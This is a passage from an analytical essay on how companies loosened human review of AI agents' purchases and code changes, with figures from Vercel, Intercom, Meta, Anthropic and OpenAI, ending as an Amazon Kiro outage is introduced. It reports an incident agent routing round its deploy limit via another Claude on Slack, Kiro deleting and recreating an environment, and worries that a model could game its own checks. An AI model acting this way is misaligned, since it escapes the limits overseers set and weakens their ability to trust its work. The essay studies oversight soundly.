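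Liability is the explanation that best fits the pattern. A mistaken purchase immediately involves a shop, a bank and a card network, any of which may end up paying for it. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each Wallet approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The record would be useful evidence if the user later disputed the charge. OpenAI hasn't said that the card companies insisted on a check for every purchase, so this is an inference from Wallet's design and from who helped build it.

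Other companies can also refuse to deal with agents. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block them from booking tickets, so users would have to book their flights themselves. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too. An agent gains no competitive advantage from acting without a person if shops and banks block it, however fast it is. For now, OpenAI may gain more from better proof of human approval than from a faster checkout.

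Weak demand may also have protected the confirmations, since a vendor has little to gain from removing a payment screen that few people reach. In March 2026, the research firm Forrester asked online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly use AI answer engines what they used them for. Completing a purchase came last, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. The survey is weak evidence about agents like dots, because it predates Wallet and its respondents belonged to Forrester's own online community.

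However, there are already signs of pressure to reduce human oversight. In 2025, OpenAI published a prompt to illustrate how its model handled a standard computer-use benchmark. The prompt gave the model full authority to act and told it that nobody would be watching, "so please don't ask for confirmation". An agent that stopped to ask would probably have failed the task. Vendors compete on such benchmarks, so they have reason to build agents that work well alone, even if they add confirmations to the finished product.

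OpenAI also expects the payment check to loosen over time, and wants users to delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. A traveller could then let a dot spend up to $800 on the Chicago trip without either of the remaining stops. The traveller would still decide how much the dot could spend, but before knowing which flight and hotel it would choose.

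## Code merged without human review at Vercel, Intercom and Mirage Security

By the spring of 2026, several companies had decided that some changes to their products no longer needed a second person to read them. Requiring human approval can delay code more than it delays a purchase, because a shopper is usually waiting to approve the purchase, while a programmer who has to approve a colleague's pull request may be busy until the next day.

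### How the delay moved to review

Writing a code change used to take much longer than checking it. Background agents reverse this, because a developer can start several at once and come back to finished pull requests that somebody still has to read. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) reports that an engineer with an agent at Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, can open as many as ten pull requests in a day.

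*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average code change at Meta roughly doubled in size within a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both increases apply to the same changes, reviewers had about three times as many lines to read per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

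Gwern's bottleneck argument fits code review well. In one large codebase at Vercel, a company that hosts websites, pull requests waited an average of 29 hours between being ready for review and being merged. If an agent writes a change in half an hour, oversight with that wait takes up about 98% of the total time, and even an infinitely fast agent would shorten the process by less than 2%.

When code changes are waiting for review, a company can accept the delay or stop requiring human review for some of them. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues for matching the review to the risk, so that a dangerous change might get extra tests, a security check and a gradual release, while a documentation fix needs far less. Vercel, Intercom and Mirage Security adopted some version of this approach.

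### Vercel's experiment

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how Vercel recently stopped requiring a person to approve every pull request to the codebase that contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. The codebase receives over 400 pull requests a week. Before the change, Vercel found that reviewers had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

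An AI classifier reads each pull request's title, description and changed lines, then labels it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity are high risk and need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, tests, documentation and features that are still switched off are usually low risk. The classifier must quote lines from the change before choosing a label, so it is harder to mislead with a reassuring title. Two fixed rules override the classifier. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the code always need a human reviewer.

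Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first the classifier labelled every pull request but the labels had no effect, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the classifier's instructions. Then an agent began posting each label and the reasons for it, so engineers could report mistakes. In the last phase, the agent approved low-risk changes. Engineers could still ask for a human review but no longer had to wait for one.

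Vercel also decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week (returning the live product to an earlier version), or if engineers turned against it. The revert limit was generous, because low-risk changes that people did review had a revert rate of only 0.39%, so unreviewed ones could have been reverted thirteen times as often without reaching it. However, Vercel also mentions a stricter threshold of 1% when it reports the results.

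The classifier flags 92% of security changes as high risk, so about one in twelve can get the low-risk label. In the design Vercel describes, that label is enough to trigger the approval. The classifier estimates how much damage a mistake could do, not whether the code contains one.

Average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9. A minority of changes that sit for days pull the average up. During the experiment, the median reviewed change merged in 2.3 hours and the median unreviewed one in half an hour. Weekly merged pull requests per engineer rose from 2.6 to 3.8.

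Vercel reports that 58% of pull requests merge without a human reviewer, which is hard to reconcile with another of its figures. People kept reviewing 43% of low-risk changes voluntarily, so only 57% of those skipped review. High-risk changes always need a reviewer, so the share of all changes that skipped review should be lower than 57%. Engineers may have asked for fewer reviews after the experiment ended, or the 58% may include changes that the agent approved and a person also read.

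### What 671 changes can show

Vercel merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. Phamous and colleagues correctly conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference, but only a large difference would have been measurable in a sample of this size.

Suppose unreviewed changes have some true revert rate *p*. The chance of seeing no reverts in 671 changes is then (1 − *p*)^671:

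| True revert rate | Reverts to expect in 671 changes | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.2% | 1.3 | 26% |
| 0.39% | 2.6 | 7% |
| 0.57% | 3.8 | 2% |
| 1% | 6.7 | 0.1% |

A true rate of 1% is very unlikely, but a rate of 0.2% would produce a clean record about a quarter of the time. Vercel used the Wilson interval, a standard way to put bounds on a proportion. With no events in *n* trials, its upper bound at 95% confidence is:

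1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 674.84 = 0.57%

For the reviewed changes, the same method gives a range from 0.11% to 1.41%. Skipping review could therefore have doubled the revert rate, for example from 0.25% to 0.5%, or had no effect, since both possibilities fit within the two groups' ranges. If review makes no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 0.39%, Vercel would need about 6,000 changes in each group.

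If about 230 changes a week skip review and this raises the revert rate by a quarter of a percentage point, Vercel gets roughly one extra revert every two weeks. Many companies would accept that in exchange for the time saved.

The bigger weakness is that engineers chose which changes skipped review. The comparison group is the 513 low-risk changes (43% of 1,184) that were reviewed, seemingly because somebody wanted a colleague to look at them. Engineers were presumably more likely to ask for review when a change made them uneasy. If so, the clean record partly reflects their own judgement, and it might not last if they stopped asking. Vercel could have tested this by randomly choosing which low-risk changes needed a reviewer.

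### What reviewers did with the spare time

Vercel argues that mandatory review was "already theater" because about half of reviews produced no comments. But a review can be useful without producing comments. The reviewer may have read the change properly and found nothing wrong, and Adams and colleagues point out that developers keep their standards higher when they expect a colleague to look at their code.

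The company also hoped that reviewers with fewer routine changes to read would pay more attention to risky ones. Their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got a first review in 9 hours instead of nearly 25. But the rate of rubber-stamping on high-risk changes fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%. If overload had been the main cause, the rate should have dropped much further.

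Reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3%. They may have been reading more carefully, but by then each risky change also carried a warning explaining the risk, which could have prompted many of the comments.

During the experiment, one rollback involved an incident. The rolled-back change affected how the site redirected visitors. The classifier had labelled it high risk, and a human reviewer approved it anyway.

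### Intercom's target

Vercel wanted design updates and A/B tests to reach customers sooner. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, had a more openly competitive reason. In 2025 its chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, set a goal of doubling the research and development department's productivity within twelve months, and the company met it in nine. It measured productivity as merged pull requests per employee in the department, so code still waiting for review did not count.

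Fin's *2×*, Curran's essay on the project, says that startups are a serious threat to companies like Intercom, which will be "dead if they don't adapt aggressively to the new world". Unlike the makers of coding agents, Intercom openly cites fear of rivals as a reason for working faster, and it identifies human review as one of the biggest things slowing it down. The pressure also reached individual employees. Intercom's Brian Scanlan said in a DX conference talk, *Doubling the productivity of your engineering team using AI*, that engineers who didn't use agents were not meeting expectations.

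Intercom sells its own AI agent and has tried to reinvent itself as an AI company, so it has an image to maintain. But it wouldn't have needed to change its performance reviews just to look modern.

Besides sorting changes by risk, Intercom's reviewing agent uses separate sub-agents to check whether a change's description makes sense, whether the code matches it, whether the logic is correct and whether anything looks unsafe. The sub-agents also trace the change's effects through the rest of the code. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a test on old pull requests in which the agent objected to a one-line edit to text on a page. Staff assumed the objection was a mistake until they found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere.

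To qualify for automatic approval, a change has to be small, come with tests and avoid sensitive or heavily used code. Scanlan said that people graded the AI's decisions on sample pull requests, and the company went ahead once the AI agreed with them more than 90% of the time. This is an odd standard for a company that considers its human reviewers unreliable, because an AI that agrees with them may also miss the same problems.

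By April 2026, the agent was evaluating about 60% of pull requests and approving 19.2% of all pull requests with no human reviewer. The ones it approved merged in a median of 14.6 minutes, compared with 75.8 minutes company-wide. In the first four weeks of wider use, Claude wrote all the code for 497 changes that the agent then approved.

### A tenfold gap in reverts

Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the part of the software that runs on its servers), compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. For the frontend, the figures were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents this as support for letting AI approve code, but the figures compare AI and human authors rather than AI and human reviewers.

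Agents wrote about 93.6% of the company's pull requests, and AI approved 19.2%. Even if every AI-approved pull request was also AI-written, people must have approved about four-fifths of the AI-written ones. Human review could therefore explain much of the low revert rate.

The human-written code is also an unusual sample. In the comments under the Fin essay, Curran defined an agent-driven pull request as one where the engineer describes the problem and Claude Code writes everything. Only about 6% of changes were made any other way. Some of those may have been emergencies, or problems too awkward to hand to an agent, and such changes would be reverted more often whoever wrote the code. If many of the human-written changes predate the switch to agents, people have also had longer to find faults in them.

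Other comparisons show a smaller advantage for AI-written code, or none. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that 1.1% of Claude Code's changes were reverted, compared with 1.6% of changes by people on the same projects. The revert rate for another agent, OpenHands, was 34% higher than for people. Danjou, in *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones*, reports that AI-assisted changes broke the shared code 1.9% of the time and other changes 4.4%, using data from customers of a company that sells merging software. Intercom's tenfold advantage seems to result from which changes its people still wrote by hand.

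Intercom also points out that humans had approved all the product changes that caused past outages, but this doesn't show how good the reviewers were, because until recently no change went out without human approval. Intercom's downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% over eleven months while deployments doubled. AI approval was running for only a few weeks of that period, so the drop is better evidence about AI-written code than about removing reviewers.

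The most relevant result comes from the pilot, where Intercom reverted none of just over 100 AI-approved changes. The true revert rate could be as high as 3.7%, calculated by the method used for Vercel.

Intercom relies heavily on catching mistakes after code is merged. It expects engineers to watch their changes go live, and a rollback takes a little under two minutes, according to Intercom's *Doing the right thing when things go wrong*. This is a form of human oversight, and probably a better one than a busy colleague's glance at the code. But it may not remain human, because the company already allows an agent to monitor the release for the engineer.

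### Mirage's list and weekly review

Mirage Security keeps a list of high-risk paths, the files and folders where a mistake could do serious harm, and a person must approve any change to them. AI approves all other changes, and once a week a person reviews every change it approved.

Those changes take effect before anyone reviews them, but someone reads them all afterwards, which neither Vercel nor Intercom requires. Changes no longer wait for review, though most of the reviewing work remains. Christiano's side of the argument would hope for this arrangement, since it slows a competitive company very little.

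If changes arrive evenly through the week, a bad one will have been live for three or four days on average before the weekly review. The reviewer may also skim a week's worth of code that already seems to work, much as developers skim permission prompts. Weekly review is better suited to spotting patterns, such as the AI repeatedly approving a certain kind of sloppy test, than to stopping individual accidents.

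A list of paths prevents an AI from deciding that the login code is harmless, and an engineer can read it to see why a change needed a person. But dangerous changes can begin in harmless-looking files. Bates gives an example from the marketing company Customer.io in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. A developer wrote a background job to find inactive users and passed a ready-made user record to an outside service. The job only needed an ID and some activity counts, but the record also contained names and email addresses, which the service would have stored. The tests passed, but the company's AI reviewer traced where the data went and referred the change to a person.

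Size by itself is also a poor guide to risk. North describes a twelve-line change that could lock a table of fifty million rows and take the product down, and a 3,000-line change, generated by a program, that carries almost no risk. Rewind's system therefore grades changes by what a group of specialised AI reviewers find. However, a fixed policy, which people checked separately for each codebase, still sends changes to passwords, encryption and access rights to a human.

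Meta combines several of these methods on a far larger scale. Its system, RADAR, excludes certain kinds of code, predicts from past incidents how risky each change is, and has an AI review the rest. The AI must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that a change is safe. Meta also requires automated sources of changes to establish a good record, which for one major type means 60 days without a production incident. RADAR had approved and merged over 331,000 changes by the time Adams and colleagues wrote about it. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

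Those ratios mostly show that RADAR can recognise safe changes. It selects the changes least likely to cause trouble, so they should cause less trouble whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues saw no decline in safety when Meta loosened the limit for some changes from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. That result is more informative, although they warn that other things were changing at the same time.

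### How AI approval passed under SOC 2

Many business customers won't buy software from a company without a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines the company's controls over areas such as security. This requirement looked like a serious obstacle for a company that wanted to drop human review.

SOC 2's rule on changes is flexible. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Academy* quotes the change management criterion, CC8.1, which expects a company to authorize, document, test and approve its changes, among other things, "to meet its objectives". The criterion doesn't mention a human reviewer. Probo's *Do you need code reviews* (2025) says SOC 2 doesn't name code review as a control, although a record of reviews is one of the most trusted ways to show compliance. The AICPA, the accountants' body that writes the criteria, says in its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) that applying them takes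 judgement.

Vercel argues that the rules require a consistent process that an auditor can check, not a colleague's opinion. When human review was mandatory, 52% of its approvals had no documentation. Every pull request now has a written risk assessment. Before expanding its system, Intercom asked its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the automated reviews and their records would satisfy SOC 2 and several other standards. Intercom labels and logs every AI approval, so an auditor sees the same kinds of evidence as before, with an AI listed as the approver.

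Separation of duties is harder to satisfy. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* explains that, under guidance the AICPA revised in 2022, no one should be able to approve or test their own work. If one copy of Claude writes a change and another approves it, it isn't clear whether they count as one party or two.

Companies differ on whether a person must approve code written by an agent. At Rewind, a bot may review an agent's change, but a person has to merge it and becomes accountable for it. North calls it unacceptable for an AI to write, review and ship its own work. At Ona, which sells coding agents, a person always clicks the merge button. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) treats that click as the approval for SOC 2 purposes, though the person may read no more than they would for an ordinary permission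 prompt. Intercom's 497 fully autonomous changes went further than Rewind would allow, but Intercom still holds the engineer who ships a change responsible for what it does.

Whether AI review could replace human review wasn't settled everywhere in 2026. In a forum post, *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, RK asked other compliance staff whether anyone had passed an audit with only AI code review and how the auditor had reacted. Kosli, a software vendor, found that the wording of its review policy still applied with an AI reviewer, but that the policy depended on four unwritten assumptions.

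An auditor's acceptance is also limited evidence of safety. A SOC 2 audit can establish that a company has a process and follows it, but that doesn't establish that the process catches bad code. The AICPA has doubts about the quality of some of these audits and planned closer monitoring of the firms that perform them, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Many people thought the rule required human review, but once companies had a commercial reason to read it closely, they fairly easily found a way to comply without one.

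### What reverts miss

Vercel and Intercom both measure harm mainly by reverts. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is better than fixing it with another one. A team that fixes its bugs with new pull requests will therefore record no reverts.

The rate can also improve while cleanup work grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that, like Intercom, had told its staff to double their output. Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so the share of changes that were reverts fell by about a fifth. The study counts this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it notes that many defects don't lead to reverts and that reverts are a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain.

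Security flaws are the most worrying omission, because a product with a security hole usually works normally until someone exploits it. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated analysis on merged bug fixes written by agents, which flagged problems including weak encryption and folders that anyone could write to. Not every such warning is a real vulnerability, but those that are could easily stay hidden for longer than the few weeks covered by Vercel's and Intercom's data.

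*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no type of vulnerability that was significantly more common overall in agents' pull requests than in people's. Passwords left in the code were less common, appearing in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. But a company that merges twice as many changes with the same rate of flaws will have twice as many flaws, and fewer people will have read the code that contains them.

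Reviewers also learn how the software works by reading it. When something breaks at night, it helps if at least two people understand the part that broke. This knowledge seems to have been declining already, even where people still review code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source projects for AI research, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that about 30% of the messages describing agents' security-related changes left out what had changed or why, and that clearer messages didn't consistently make a change more likely to be accepted.

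At Meta, Adams and colleagues judged that the company was losing little knowledge so far, because RADAR handles changes unlike the ones people usually review. They thought this could change as RADAR takes on more. Intercom is in a similar position. At the time of Curran's essay, 86% of its AI-approved changes were 20 lines or fewer, and a colleague would have learned little from reviewing most of them. But the company wanted AI to approve more than half of all pull requests.

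Scanlan expected to get there mainly by having engineers break their work into the small changes that the AI will approve. Each change would look as safe as the ones Intercom has already tested, but an engineer could build a whole feature out of twenty of them without a colleague reading any of it.

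## Code review inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI sell rival coding agents and use them heavily on their own software. Few companies are under more pressure to move fast, so if competition removes human review, it should do so early at these two. At both companies, AI now does most of the code review on at least one team, and some changes go out without a person's approval.

### Thirty thousand changes a day

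In May 2026, Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day into its monorepo, a large codebase that many teams share. By early September it was merging about 17,000 a day, according to a chart in a company post that Willison (2026) discusses in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. The post also gives a figure of over 30,000 a day for September, but that seems to reflect one very busy day, September 9, when merges peaked at 30,401. Sevenfold growth in under four months is therefore a safer estimate.

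The unit of measurement also changed between late May and mid-July, when Anthropic moved almost entirely from pull requests to change requests in Antique, a review system it built. If agents split their work into smaller pieces in Antique, the chart overstates the growth. Anthropic also replaced Git, the standard version control software, with its own system, Scion. One of Scion's engineers said working offline wasn't important because Claude, by far Scion's heaviest user, is always online.

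Reviewing 30,000 changes at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or a full working day for more than 300 people. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, warns of a bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law, the rule behind Gwern's prediction. Clinton says it quickly became obvious that the team could only move as fast as people could review code.

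However, the volume of changes is partly a choice. A company with no rivals could limit its agents to as many changes as its staff can read. Anthropic instead had seven people spend five months rebuilding its source control to keep up with its agents. That suggests pressure to move fast, though a company excited about its own product might do the same without rivals.

### From "a human call" to a classifier

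When Anthropic launched its AI reviewer in March 2026, it told customers that the reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* presented the reviewer as a way to help people cover more code. Inside the company, the share of pull requests that got substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%.

The Claude Code team was already working towards less human review. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), published in July, team member Cat Wu said the goal was "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop". People reviewed everything at first. Over more than six months, the team stopped requiring human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching every issue in them. By July, Claude alone was reviewing many changes to the outer layers of the product.

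By October, the team was using a classifier to determine whether each change needed approval from nobody, one person or two. Vercel's similar system has only two levels. Anthropic's customers can now delegate approvals too. With *Claude Approvals*, a company writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code, and where Claude may approve.

Anthropic's advice to customers can be more cautious than its own practice. Its training material, *AI in the PR review loop*, describes a setup in which the AI reports findings but neither approves nor blocks a change. A code owner, the person responsible for that part of the codebase, still has to approve it.

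### One change, layer by layer

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to fix a display bug in the Claude Code desktop app. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. A second agent then reads the changed lines without seeing the conversation that produced them. Most review now happens at this stage, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026).

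Opening the pull request starts three automated checks:

- **Continuous integration (CI)** runs tests on every platform the product supports. A failure blocks the merge.
- **AI code review** sends several Claude agents to look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the ones that survive are ranked by severity.
- **Security review** is a separate pass. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.

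The classifier then sets how many people must approve the change. For a small display fix, it might require none. Next, a merge queue applies the change to the latest version of the shared code and repeats the checks, because two changes that work separately can break each other.

Anthropic's employees get the fix first, behind a feature flag, which can turn new code off without a new release. The fix then goes to users who have chosen the latest version, and later to those on the stable one. Its author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag, correct the problem with another change, or revert the fix.

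Agents also do much of the work between these steps. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that on this team an agent commonly deals with failed tests, reviewers' comments and merge conflicts. A pull request's author may return to find that an agent has already revised it.

The process is still changing. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team also acknowledges it doesn't yet have one control.

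### Code that still needs a person

According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a person must always approve changes to billing, the auto-updater and the CI files, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The owner of the system prompt, which contains Claude Code's standing instructions, must approve every change to it. Owners also review the most critical changes to the product's core.

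The likely reasons are that a faulty auto-updater could break users' installations along with the means of repairing them, and that an agent that could edit the CI files could weaken the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes.

Elsewhere in the company, some entire codebases strictly require human approval. Where AI approves changes, Anthropic logs every approval and people check a sample, weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which people approve its comments until they trust it. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past it.

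Clinton describes one case in which human review stopped an agent from bypassing its limits. Anthropic has an agent that investigates incidents but isn't allowed to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude on Slack, one that could write code, and asked it to push a fix. The fix may have been good, but nobody had planned for this workaround. The review gate caught it because, unlike Schulman's leash, the gate didn't rely on the model to recognise when it should ask. Clinton concluded that limits should apply to access and actions, not to a model's instructions.

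### At most one human, who may be the author

The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they make and how long changes wait for them. Wang says that if reverts or incidents rise, the team has only moved human time rather than saved it. The rule is sensible because it subtracts the time spent on repairs from the time saved in review.

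The goal is less strict than it sounds because it counts the author. Under ordinary review, one person writes the code and another reads it. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, so the author is often the person who asked for a change. If that person only describes the bug and accepts the result, no one has read the code. If they read it carefully, they do much the same job as a traditional reviewer, although they may be too attached to the idea to question it.

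By July, an agent that works in Slack was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Users can tell it to watch a channel for bug reports and propose a fix for each one, so some changes may not begin with a person's request.

Between June and September, merged pull requests in Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Claude Code has its own repository, so these figures don't cover the monorepo. The lower revert rate counts against the prediction that less human review means worse code. But if merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%.

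Other things changed in those months. Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 between June and September, and better models probably write fewer bugs whoever reviews the code. Reverts undercount failures here too, because the team can also deal with a fault by switching off a flag. The anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) suggests in *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* that the team may also have become better at choosing low-risk work for agents.

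Anthropic also tested its automated checks against past failures and found that they would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. All those bugs had got past whatever review existed at the time, so this is an improvement, but the new checks would probably have missed the other two-thirds.

### Claude checking Claude

Layers of review work best when they fail independently. If three checks each miss 20% of bugs, and their misses are unrelated, a bug has a 0.8% chance of getting past all three. If they all miss the same bugs, the chance stays at 20%.

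This is paddo's main objection, since all of the team's AI reviewers are Claude. In paddo's own trials on one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, so asking Claude to vote five times wouldn't have helped. A Gemini model passed both tests every time.

paddo also looked at 51 occasions when a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found a serious bug. The bugs included a refund counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files. These numbers are rough, as paddo says. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request supplied 12 of the 29 cases. Claude was also reviewing at medium effort, without Anthropic's teams of agents, so the result can't be used to estimate what Anthropic's process misses.

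Clinton argues that agents "do not share biases and blindspots" when each has a narrow task. Narrow tasks should help catch bugs that a reviewer misses because it is checking too many things at once, but they seem much less likely to help when the model misunderstands the code the same way every time. The team has one good defence: it turns past incidents into test cases and rejects any change to the reviewer that doesn't improve its score, though it can only add these cases after something has gone wrong.

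### Who understands the code

Wang says a second purpose of code review is to spread knowledge of the code through the team. The best-known criticism of Anthropic's process is that nobody now has a full picture of the codebase. The team replied, "we don't think anyone needs to", because Claude can explain any part of it on demand. *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung 2026) describes the same change in daily work, where engineers used to find the person who had written the code and now ask Claude first.

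The team has a point, since hardly anyone understands all of a large codebase, however it was written. But without mandatory review, the product may have parts that nobody understands because nobody has read them.

claudenews (2026), in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, objects that if Claude both writes the code and explains it, people need some way to tell when it is confidently wrong. An explanation can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug. Tests offer some protection because they check what the code does, but they only cover what someone thought to test.

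People can easily lose track of the changes agents make. In one case reported by the publisher O'Reilly, a colleague's Claude fixed an issue that Wu hadn't got around to. She learned of the fix only when her own Claude found that it had already been merged.

### How OpenAI reviews agents' code

OpenAI was automatically reviewing every internal pull request by December 2025. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments led to code changes. They call over-reliance on the reviewer a serious risk and describe it as a support tool, "not a replacement for careful judgment".

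Two months later, Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) described a much looser arrangement on another OpenAI team. The small team spent five months building an internal product in which Codex wrote every line. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents often merged their own changes. Three engineers got through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo explains that when agents produce far more than people can check, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

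| | Claude Code team, October 2026 | Lopopolo's team, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human approval** | Nobody, one person or two, depending on risk | Optional |
| **Exceptions** | Some code always needs a person | Agent asks for help when a task needs judgement |
| **Failed tests** | Block the merge | Few blocking checks; unreliable tests often get another run |
| **Users** | The public | Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers |

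The difference in users justifies some of the difference in caution. But the two teams also came to trust AI review in different ways. The Claude Code team removed human reviewers from particular files after checking what the AI caught. The OpenAI team came to trust the code's quality "by necessity", according to an interview by the software company Tessl, when a third engineer joined and pull requests came in faster than the team could review them. This suggests that growing trust doesn't fully explain the decline in oversight, because the OpenAI team fell behind on reviews before it trusted the agents.

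Working at this speed produced what the team called "AI slop", and for a while it spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning this up. The team later wrote its standards into the codebase and had agents look for violations. People could check most of the resulting clean-up changes in under a minute.

OpenAI has since used agents in the same way on a commercial product. At a conference in November, Brian Yang described how the company built ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) lists layered tests, sandboxes and pull requests reviewed in batches among the safeguards. Yang warned of sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents, and recommended adopting the approach gradually.

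Tibo Sottiaux, who runs Codex at OpenAI, said on a podcast that an AI security scan is mandatory for all pull requests and automatically blocks any it flags, according to 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo*. He thinks people should focus on what a change is for and whether it is worth making, which they can discuss outside the pull request.

OpenAI's accounts show that AI reviews all its code and that at least one team made human review optional. They don't show whether most of its code still needs a person's approval. Anthropic has been clearer about where it still requires human approval.

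### Why other companies should be careful

Both companies profit if customers come to trust AI review. Anthropic's reviewer cost an average of $15 to $25 per review at its March launch. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company launched another set of reviewing agents, Claude Ship, in November. When Anthropic describes how well its own engineers get on without human reviewers, it is also advertising these products.

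They also have resources that most companies don't. At those prices, reviewing a day's 30,000 changes would cost $450,000 to $750,000. Anthropic runs its own models, so it doesn't pay the retail price. Its engineers can improve the reviewer when it fails, and its employees can find thousands of faults before customers see them.

The product also helps, because the Claude Code team can switch off a bad feature quickly, whereas a company that makes medical devices or moves money may not be able to undo the harm. Lopopolo warns that his team's results depend on tools built for that codebase and shouldn't be assumed to carry over without similar investment.

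### Code that builds the next model

These two companies matter more than their size suggests, because their code includes the software that produces new AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Clinton says that some codebases still require strict human approval, but doesn't say whether they include the code for training and testing models.

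A bug in a safety test could do more harm than one in Claude Code, which annoys users until somebody reverts it. The faulty test could make a dangerous model look safe, and that model might then write and review code for its successor. Reverts and incidents are poor warnings of this failure, because a test that wrongly passes every model doesn't crash or cause an outage.

OpenAI's AI reviewer has protected important experiments and exposed inconsistencies in evaluation data that researchers had trusted. But the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, and Trębacz and colleagues worry that it could learn to game its own checks. They found that people changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% on those written by people, and took this as a sign that oversight wasn't weakening much. However, the comparison only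 covers problems the reviewer mentioned, so it would miss a model that had learned not to flag its own mistakes.

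## Amazon and Replit after AI-related failures

Most of the companies described so far loosened their requirements for human approval while their agents were working well. A company's response after an agent has broken something is a harder test for the competitiveness objection. Gwern himself thought that fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents. If accidents reliably lead companies to put people back in charge, they counter the pressure from competition, and human approval could settle at some sensible level instead of disappearing.

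Amazon and Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing it to an agent, both had embarrassing failures in 2025 and tightened their controls afterwards. Replit's response is fairly easy to follow, but Amazon's is harder because the company and the press disagree about what went wrong and what Amazon changed.

### Kiro and the thirteen-hour interruption

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lost Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending, in mainland China for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

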